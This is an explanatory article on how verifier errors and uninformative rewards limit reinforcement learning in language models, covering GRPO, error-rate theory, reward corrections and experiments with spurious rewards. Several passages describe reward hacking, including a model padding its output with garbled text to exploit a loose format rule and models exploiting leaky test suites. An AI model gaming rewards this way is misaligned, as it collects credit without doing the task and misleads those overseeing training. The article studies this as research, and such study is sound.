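# How noisy or unverifiable rewards limit capability gains from reinforcement learning and self-play

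## How rewards teach a model, and five ways they can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, that grades the attempt. Training then adjusts the system to make higher-scoring kinds of attempts more common. Programs that play Go and Atari video games passed human level this way, and AI developers now use the method to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at mathematics and programming.

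The training procedure gets information about the task only through the reward. If the reward tracks success, the model gets better at the task. If it tracks something else, the model gets better at that instead, and if it tracks nothing, the model drifts. The quality of the reward therefore limits what the method can achieve, and this limit matters more as developers extend the method from mathematics to fields such as law and finance, where checking an answer is hard.

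The verifier is whatever assigns the reward. It can be an answer key, a unit test (a short program that runs code and checks the output), a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person. When an automatic check decides whether an attempt succeeded, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual signals: correct answers, the share of tests passed, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and scores from a simulator.

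### One training step

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. A language model writes its solution one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same problem gives a different attempt each time. One complete attempt is a rollout. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide the training step into four parts. The model writes a group of rollouts. The verifier scores each one, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program compares each score with the group's average. Then it changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities, so that the above-average rollouts become more likely and the below-average ones less. As a formula, this policy-gradient update is

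Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the problem, yᵢ is one of the G rollouts, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes that rollout. Moving the parameters θ in the direction ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) makes the rollout more likely. The advantage Aᵢ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. The learning rate η keeps every step small. Researchers call the model's rule for choosing what to write its "policy".

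The most common recipe for the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group as its own yardstick:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

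Every token in a rollout then receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake, training reinforces the mistake along with the correct steps, and it relies on many rollouts to distinguish them.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and three are correct. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.48. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. The table also shows what happens to this group when the verifier makes a mistake, and what happens when the rewards provide no learning signal.

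| Verdicts on eight rollouts | Average reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right answers accepted, five wrong ones rejected | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One wrong answer accepted as well | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One of the three right answers rejected | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| All eight wrong and rejected | 0 | none accepted | 0 |

In the second row, training reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as each of the three right answers, which get less reinforcement than in the first row. In the third row, it discourages a right answer along with the wrong ones. The last row contains no grading mistakes, but the model learns nothing from the step because no rollout's reward differs from the average. The same would happen if all eight rollouts succeeded.

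### Measuring the verifier and the model

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's J, a single measure of how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. In most real work, neither rate is zero. Unit tests try only a handful of inputs, so a faulty program can pass them all. For false negatives, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares answers as strings of characters. It would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has (6 − e²)/6e², although the two are equal.

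Games are the exception. The rules of Go determine who has won any finished game, and a program can apply them millions of times without error, using very little computation. Games also suit self-play, in which copies of a system serve as its opponents (or, in other settings, generate its tasks), so the difficulty rises as the system improves. The rules still determine the winner, and no player can alter them.

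Measuring the model needs some care too, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made it standard with Codex, an early programming model that solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Their way to estimate it is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would miss them all:

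pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With the eight rollouts above, pass@1 is 3/8. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.64, and pass@4 is already 0.93.

### Five faults

A reward can fail in at least five ways, and everyday life has all of them.

A machine that marks multiple-choice sheets might misread one in fifty because of dust on its lens. This is random error, meaning that the chance of a mistake may depend on whether the answer is right but not on anything else in it. Some candidates lose a mark and some gain one, but nobody can raise their score by writing answers that the machine is more likely to misread.

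Systematic errors, by contrast, are tied to a feature of the task or the answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. If an examiner gives long essays higher marks regardless of content, for example, pupils learn to write longer essays. The character-by-character checker's error is also systematic, since it rejects the same correct fraction every time. Collecting reward through such an error without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

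Chance in the outcome is a different problem, because it adds noise to the reward even when the verifier is perfect. A poker player can bet everything on the better hand and lose to the last card. The pot goes to the right player, but the result is poor evidence about whether the bet was good. Only a long run of hands will separate good players from lucky ones, which is why rating systems such as Elo use results from many games.

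Rewards can also come late or rarely. A forester who spaces her oaks badly may not find out for forty years, and by then many other decisions could equally explain the result. A thief trying combinations on a four-digit lock learns immediately and accurately whether each one works, but almost every try fails, and he gets no more feedback for three correct digits than for none.

Finally, there may be no outside check. Someone who learns a language alone from old novels, and marks her own exercises by whether they sound right, will correct her slips but reinforce her misconceptions. The counterpart in training is an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or the majority vote among its answers.

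A reward can also have several of these faults at once. A doctor who treats back pain, for example, has patients who recover by luck, report back late, and say out of politeness that they feel better than they do.

For each fault, we can ask whether it slows learning, whether it lowers the level that learning finally reaches, and whether it changes what the model learns. Discussions of "noisy rewards" often run these questions together. The title *Rate or Fate?* refers to the distinction between the first two, which is harder to see in practice than in theory because experiments end. If a run stops after 200 steps, researchers can't tell from it whether the model is learning slowly or has stalled, and the difference may not matter to a developer with a fixed budget.

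Answering the third question requires looking at the outputs as well as the score. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from a trial on a model with 104 billion parameters. Part of the reward depended on format, and one version of the format rule required only that the reasoning sit between two markers and set no condition on how the response ended. The model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, so a chart of the reward alone would have suggested that the model was learning nothing. A stricter rule, which gave credit only to responses that stopped after the answer, eliminated the garbled text.

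### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Even a perfect verifier can grade only what the model writes. The sum in the update formula runs over sampled rollouts, so a solution that is never sampled never receives an advantage. In the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyse, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Real language models seldom assign zero probability to any text, but a correct solution can still be too unlikely to appear in a practical number of attempts.

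That barrier is behind a long dispute over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only sharpens those of the base model, the model before this training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing trained and base models at large k. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but by the time k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models had overtaken them, in one case by about nine points at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that training makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find, while somewhat narrowing the range of solutions it can find.

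One objection is that a falling pass@256 total may hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is effectively 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches so that it no longer solves other problems. Tracking individual problems, they found some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts but that became solvable during training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct answer in the group, such training can work only by making wrong answers less likely. GRPO would not do this, because it subtracts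 the group's average reward, which leaves no signal when every answer is wrong.

A second objection is arithmetical. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, describe a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, so it will usually fail 128 times in a row. If training raises each step to 70%, the model succeeds 17% of the time. In their experiments, models trained only on single operations in invented algebras improved on unseen problems of two to five operations, roughly as the product of the step accuracies predicts. But whether the untrained model seems able to solve the problem depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. Given 1,024 attempts, it would solve the five-step problem about 92% of the time, and a critic could say that it had the ability all along.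 That reply is weaker for longer chains. At ten steps, the same step accuracies give about six successes in a million attempts before training and one in 35 after.

Work from October 2026 favors the sharpening view on most measurements so far, but doesn't support the stronger claim that coverage can never grow. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) split the gains of 20 released models into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems where the starting model had finished all eight tries and got each one wrong. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new solves after resampling or reading the answers. The starting models had already learned to reason at length from stronger models, which may have left less for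 RL to add.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write competition solutions and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The base model could evidently do nearly all of the work but lacked a small number of decisions about where to go next. Whether those decisions count as a new ability depends on how one defines the term.

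Coverage does grow on some tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that pass@1024 usually fell, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, and pass@1 rose too. In a trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues saw pass@1024 rise early and then level off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Nearly all the other evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unclear how coverage changes in the largest commercial systems.

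Some researchers try to get past the barrier by helping the model to its first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems slightly too hard for the model, adds a little guidance from a teacher until some rollouts succeed, and then trains the model with the reward. This widened the range of problems the model could solve. Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical setup to an 8-billion-parameter model for physics problems that it almost never solved, but they showed no clear benefit over ordinary training on new problems. Reward began to raise the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

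## Random verifier errors: the theory

Researchers worked out how random errors affect learning decades before anyone trained a language model with rewards. They studied classification, in which a program has to find the rule behind labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied what happens when some labels are wrong. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first formal treatment of the problem in learning theory. In the simplest version, each label is flipped with probability e, independently of everything else.

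### The cost of noisy labels

Suppose two candidate rules disagree on some examples, and one of them is the true rule. On those examples, the true rule matches the noisy label with probability 1 − e and the false rule with probability e, a difference of 1 − 2e. This difference is 1 with clean labels, 0.6 at e = 0.2, and 0 at e = 0.5.

The program has to detect this lead in a finite sample, where luck can favor either rule. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. If noise cuts the lead to a fifth, the effect of luck must also fall to a fifth, which takes 25 times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

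| Labels flipped | Remaining lead, 1 − 2e | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Raising the noise rate from zero to 20% less than triples the number of examples needed, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it. At any noise rate below one half, enough examples will still identify the right rule, and Angluin and Laird showed that the program can also estimate the noise rate from the noisy data. Finding the best-fitting rule still takes too much computing time in general, although they found a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

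Most verifiers accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates, so a single error rate can't describe them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) covered this case in *Learning with Noisy Labels* by letting the chance that a label is flipped depend on the true label. They also found a way to adjust any loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) so that the noise cancels on average. Researchers have since adapted this method to rewards.

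### From labels to rewards

In RLVR, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) take the place of e. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong answer with probability FPR, so the average lead of right answers over wrong ones is Youden's J:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

When both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, as in the table.

J can be very different from accuracy. If 95% of attempts at a problem are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but its J is zero.

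Rad and colleagues derived what J does to training with GRPO. They treat each problem as a slot machine with several arms, where each arm is a recurring way of answering and the model's probabilities determine how often it pulls each one. The simplest version has two arms, a right answer and a wrong one. Let p be the probability of the wrong one. The average reward over many rollouts is then

q = (1 − FNR)(1 − p) + FPR · p = (1 − FNR) − Jp

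and because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts q from each reward, which leaves the gap between right and wrong answers at J, and then divides by σ. So the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong answer by

J/σ

For example, if FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2, then J = 0.7. For a model that is right half the time, q is 0.45, σ is about 0.5, and the gap is about 1.4. With a perfect verifier, the gap would be 2.

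The effect on p also depends on p itself. Training learns from the contrast between right and wrong rollouts, and there is little contrast when nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong. This contributes a factor of p(1 − p). A second such factor comes from the way a language model converts internal scores into probabilities: the conversion flattens at both ends, so a given change in score barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1. With η for the learning rate and t for the number of steps, the result is

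dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

With more than two arms, the right-hand side gains a positive factor that depends on how the model spreads its probability among the arms. This version is also relevant to the dispute over whether RLVR narrows a model's range, because as long as J is positive, the correct approach that starts out most likely crowds out the other correct approaches, even with a perfect verifier. Random errors change only how fast this happens.

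### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right side of the equation is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves.

If J is positive, p falls toward zero and the model learns. If J is zero, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so training has no systematic direction. The model still changes, but at random, because verdicts in any one group of rollouts vary by chance. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which the frequency of a gene changes by chance in a small population. If J is negative, wrong answers have the higher average advantage, so training makes them more common until they take over, and more computing power only speeds this up. In Rad and colleagues' training runs with injected errors, the direction of learning also changed at J = 0.

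A mistake in an answer key can make a verifier worse than a coin toss on that problem. The verifier rejects every right answer, so FNR is 1 and J equals −FPR. Training then reinforces any of the model's wrong answers that match the faulty key. If none match, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that RLVR differs from ordinary classification in that a label influences training only if the model can produce rollouts that match it.

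### What "rate, not fate" leaves out

Because p goes to zero whenever J is positive, Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final outcome. As a rule of thumb, they say training takes 1/J times as many steps, or roughly twice as many at J = 0.5. But the slowdown in their equation isn't constant, because σ also depends on the errors.

The difference is largest late in training. When a model already solves a problem 99% of the time, a perfect verifier rejects only its rare mistakes, and a single rejection in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. A verifier with FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2 rejects about a fifth of this model's rollouts, but 96% of those rejected are correct, so a rejection is very weak evidence of a mistake.

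In the equation, a perfect verifier lets σ shrink toward zero as mistakes become rare, and dividing by a small σ keeps the updates large. False negatives stop σ from shrinking. For late training, Rad and colleagues derive

- p ≈ 4/(η²t²) with a perfect verifier
- p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (ηJt) with false negatives

With a perfect verifier, the error after t steps falls as 1/t², but with false negatives it falls as 1/t. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps in the first case and 10 times as many in the second. For a hundredfold cut, the figures are 10 and 100, so the slowdown keeps growing as the model improves.

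Solving the two-arm equation numerically shows that this matters well before the error gets close to zero. Each verifier in the next table has J = 0.7, so the rule of thumb gives a slowdown of 1.4 for every entry. Each entry is the number of training steps divided by the number a perfect verifier would need.

| Verifier | From 1% right to 50% | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% | From 50% to 99.9% |
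|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.3, FNR 0 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| FPR 0, FNR 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

J determines the direction of learning but not how much verifier errors hinder it. False positives are especially harmful when right answers are rare, because most of the accepted rollouts are then wrong, while false negatives are especially harmful when wrong answers are rare. For a given J, the more harmful kind of error changes from false positives to false negatives when the model reaches 50% accuracy.

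In experiments by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, a model that started at about 13% accuracy did slightly better with only false negatives than with only false positives. The equation predicts this order because, at 13% accuracy, the model is still in the range where false positives do more harm. Rad and colleagues take the result as support for the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates favor the opposite order, since the error falls as 1/t² when there are no false negatives.

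In the noisy-label theory, the number of labels needed grows as 1/J², while the rule of thumb has only 1/J. They differ because the equation describes average motion, as if every step used an unlimited number of rollouts. A real step also has a random part, which does not shrink along with J. If J drops to a fifth of its value, the run needs five times as many steps to make the same progress, and the random parts of the extra steps accumulate. To keep the accumulated randomness at its old level, the developer also has to cut the learning rate to a fifth, which brings the total to 25 times as many steps, in agreement with the noisy-label theory.

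Noise can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving its probabilities far from those of the starting model. Training settles at the accuracy where reward and penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal lowers that accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under a fixed penalty a noisy run always settles at a lower accuracy than a clean one, however long it lasts. This is consistent with the result of Rad and colleagues, who get full recovery only without the penalty and derive a similar balance point with it.

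The shortfall depends steeply on the weight of the penalty. One example is a problem that the starting model solves 10% of the time, with FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues gives a final accuracy of 65% with the noisy verifier and almost 100% with a perfect one. At a weight of 0.2, accuracy with the noisy verifier rises to 99.9%.

### Correcting the reward

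A developer who knows the error rates can remove the bias from the reward r:

corrected reward = (r − FPR)/J

This is the adjustment of Natarajan and colleagues applied to rewards. With FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2, an accepted rollout gets 0.9/0.7, or 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.143. The averages come out as they should:

- right answer: 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1
- wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0

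The correction adds no information. At J = 0.1, it makes the rewards for accepted and rejected rollouts differ by 10, although the true difference between right and wrong answers is still 1. The rest is noise, and averaging it out still takes 1/J² times as many samples, just as it did before the correction.

In GRPO the correction has no effect at all. It multiplies every reward by a = 1/J and adds b = −FPR/J. Write r̄ for the group's average reward and s for its standard deviation. The new advantage is

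[(ar + b) − (ar̄ + b)] / (as) = (r − r̄)/s

which is the old one. If the verifier accepts four of eight rollouts, those four get an advantage of +1 with or without the correction.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, does not cancel the correction. However, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which acts much like a higher learning rate and, if there is a KL penalty, weakens the penalty relative to the reward term. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes one published correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

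Random errors don't change the direction of the average update. El Mansouri and colleagues show that on each problem the average noisy update equals the clean update times J · (clean σ)/(noisy σ). Correcting for the errors can therefore change only the size of the steps and which problems get the larger ones.

In GRPO, verifier errors shrink the updates on some problems more than on others. At the error rates above, an update keeps 70% of its error-free size on a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 47% on one that it solves 90% of the time. To undo this imbalance, El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards and then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have without verifier errors. To get this estimate, they compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to the errors. The estimate is rough in a small group. For example,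 if the verifier accepts seven of eight rollouts, the estimated variance is −0.09, and the program has to replace it with a small positive number.

They tested the method with reward models, which are trained to score answers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems, put mistakes into half of the correct answers, and counted how often the reward model misjudged them. This estimate requires some trusted answers and assumes that the reward model misjudges artificial mistakes as often as a language model's own. The number of answers needed for a given relative precision again grows as 1/J².

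The largest gain came with Dr. GRPO and a reward model that rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. A small Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. At these error rates, the correction multiplies the reward part of each update by 1.7, so a higher learning rate might have worked as well.

The evidence for the GRPO version is weaker than it looks. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.47% without correction, 72.82% with the reward formula alone, and 79.12% with both the formula and the adjusted standard deviation. GRPO cancels the reward formula when it is used alone, so the first two runs should have been equivalent, though El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop between them as confirmation that both parts are necessary. The 3.65-point drop is probably run-to-run variation, and it is larger than the full method's 2.65-point gain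 over no correction. The gain with a second reward model was similar, at 2.81 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The "backward" correction removes the bias from the reward, as above, and needs both error rates. The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR), because it can weight accepted rollouts by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 here. On average, a right answer then gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training pushes wrong answers down, and right answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose. Because nothing is divided by J, the weights stay small even when the verifier is very noisy. In the paper's experiments, the forward correction remained stable under heavier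 noise and learned faster.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that both corrections are applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them. A small language model estimates the false negative rate during training by rechecking about a tenth of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Even with the true error rates, the forward correction failed when the wrong entries in the answer key followed the model's own mistakes.

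### What the theory assumes

The result that any positive J is enough depends on conditions that real verifiers often violate.

The theory requires errors to be random rather than systematic, with the verifier drawing them afresh each time. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that real test suites accept the same wrong programs every time. The false positive rate for such a program is 1, so even if J is high on average, training rewards the program as much as a correct one, and a model can learn to exploit the error.

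Errors shared by all the rollouts in a group can be fairly harmless if they are redrawn at random each time. Plesner and colleagues show that if all of a group's rewards are reversed together with probability e, the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2e times the clean one. Separate errors on each rollout can be worse. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier gives no signal, and neither does reversing the whole group's rewards. But if the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers by accident, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Such errors cancel on average, but they make training more erratic.

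The shrinkage is also no longer proportional when training uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities. Rad and colleagues find that clipping makes little difference if the steps are small enough.

**Fixed error rates.** If the verifier's error rates change, the equation still holds at each moment, but J has to stay positive throughout. Gupta and Joshi report on a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. With the strong model, its J could be at most 0.17, even if it never rejected a right answer. Error rates also vary between problems. The same verifier rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Each problem has its own equation, so J can be good on average while the model learns the wrong thing on some problems.

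Even a perfect verifier cannot reinforce correct answers that the model never produces. When correct answers are rare, verifier errors make it harder for learning to start. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts, a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 accepts about twelve wrong answers for every correct one.

"Rate, not fate" describes the limit of endless training, which no developer reaches. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that increasing the number of rollouts per problem (the group size) to compensate for verifier errors still left a lasting gap in accuracy. This doesn't refute the equation, which does not include group size. Larger groups make each training step less erratic, but they don't replace the additional steps that a low J requires. A developer therefore cannot count on larger groups to compensate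 for a poor verifier.

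## Random verifier errors: the experiments

The theory predicts that random errors slow a model's learning without stopping it. Two studies from 2025 seemed to show that errors barely matter, or even that the reward doesn't need to depend on the answer.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they reversed the rewards of all its rollouts with a set probability. Without reversals, accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of the rewards reversed, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where the reward contains no information about correctness, training collapsed.

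Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 0.2, so the rule of thumb predicts that training will take five times as many steps. Yet the noisy run leveled off within the same 150 steps. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They stopped checking answers and instead gave the model a fortieth of a point for each of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", that appeared in its solution. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the solutions grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A reward that ignored the answer came within two points of the noisy verifier and within six points of the perfect one. Most of the rise in accuracy from 5% did not require information about which answers were right, so noise in that information could have little effect.

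The low starting point is also suspicious. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different prompt and measured 41.6% for the same model before training, so more than half of the 67-point gain in the noisy run may have come from adapting to the prompt.

Lv and colleagues found that training tolerated less reward error on open-ended questions, where reward models graded the responses. GPT-4o compared the trained models on 200 questions. Training with a reward model that was 85% accurate gave a net advantage of only 4% over one that was 75% accurate, but 25% over one that was 65% accurate. These results don't isolate the effect of random error, because a reward model's mistakes depend on the text it reads. The least accurate reward model also gave most responses similar scores, which weakens the training signal even when its rankings are right.

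### Gains from uninformative rewards

Shao and colleagues removed the information from the reward altogether. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra mathematical pretraining, for 300 steps with several rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
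| An answer labeled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin flip has a J of zero, so the theory predicts drift in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the limit on how far updates can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token starts at a probability of 0.9. The upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops an update that raises this token's probability. The lower limit is 0.72, and clipping stops updates that push the probability below it. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards would otherwise balance, so clipping makes the model favor what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

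Strengthening old habits helped this model because one of them, writing Python code, was useful. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 61% of the solutions with code and 28% of those without. Training on coin-flip rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The Llama models from Meta and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI had no such helpful habit, and uninformative rewards mostly left them unchanged or made them worse.

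Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

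Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on arithmetic expressions randomly generated after the model's release. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach mathematics, but it doesn't show that memorization explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for a long calculation.

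Two later studies disagree about the role of memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the Qwen network. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasizes the effect of clipping on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Its training problems came from datasets not listed as training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that does not address Wu and colleagues' concern, which is about leaked test problems.

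Weak baselines also inflated the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends, sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the scores the models had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, which requires no further training.

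Shao and colleagues have since become more cautious. In the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, they suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. In the February 2026 revision, they write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends that researchers include such rewards as a control.

### Answer keys with wrong entries

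The result for wrong labels had a simpler problem, which was that some of the labels were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and the checker sometimes failed to recognize the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang searched the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, an automatic checker and a second model as judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the entries, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

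They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again with GRPO. Compared with clean training, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on AIME and AMC, two sets of American competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. In the original experiment, training on wrong labels had beaten this format reward by about ten points. Some of the "wrong" labels in that experiment were actually right, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two results come from separate sets of runs.

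Even with the corrected labels, the model's pass@1 stayed above that of the untrained model, but with more attempts its score fell as much as 6.1 points below. Zhu and Kang suggest that the model was reinforcing its own misconceptions, because the wrong labels came from its own earlier answers. It collected 149% more reward on them than on the correct labels, and it had lower entropy and wrote shorter solutions.

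Labels with no connection to the model's answers did far more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer in the answer key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is compatible with the coin-flip result because the two rewards make different errors. A coin flip accepts right and wrong answers equally often and changes from one rollout to the next, whereas a random number in the key rejects nearly every right answer, and the few answers it accepts are almost always wrong.

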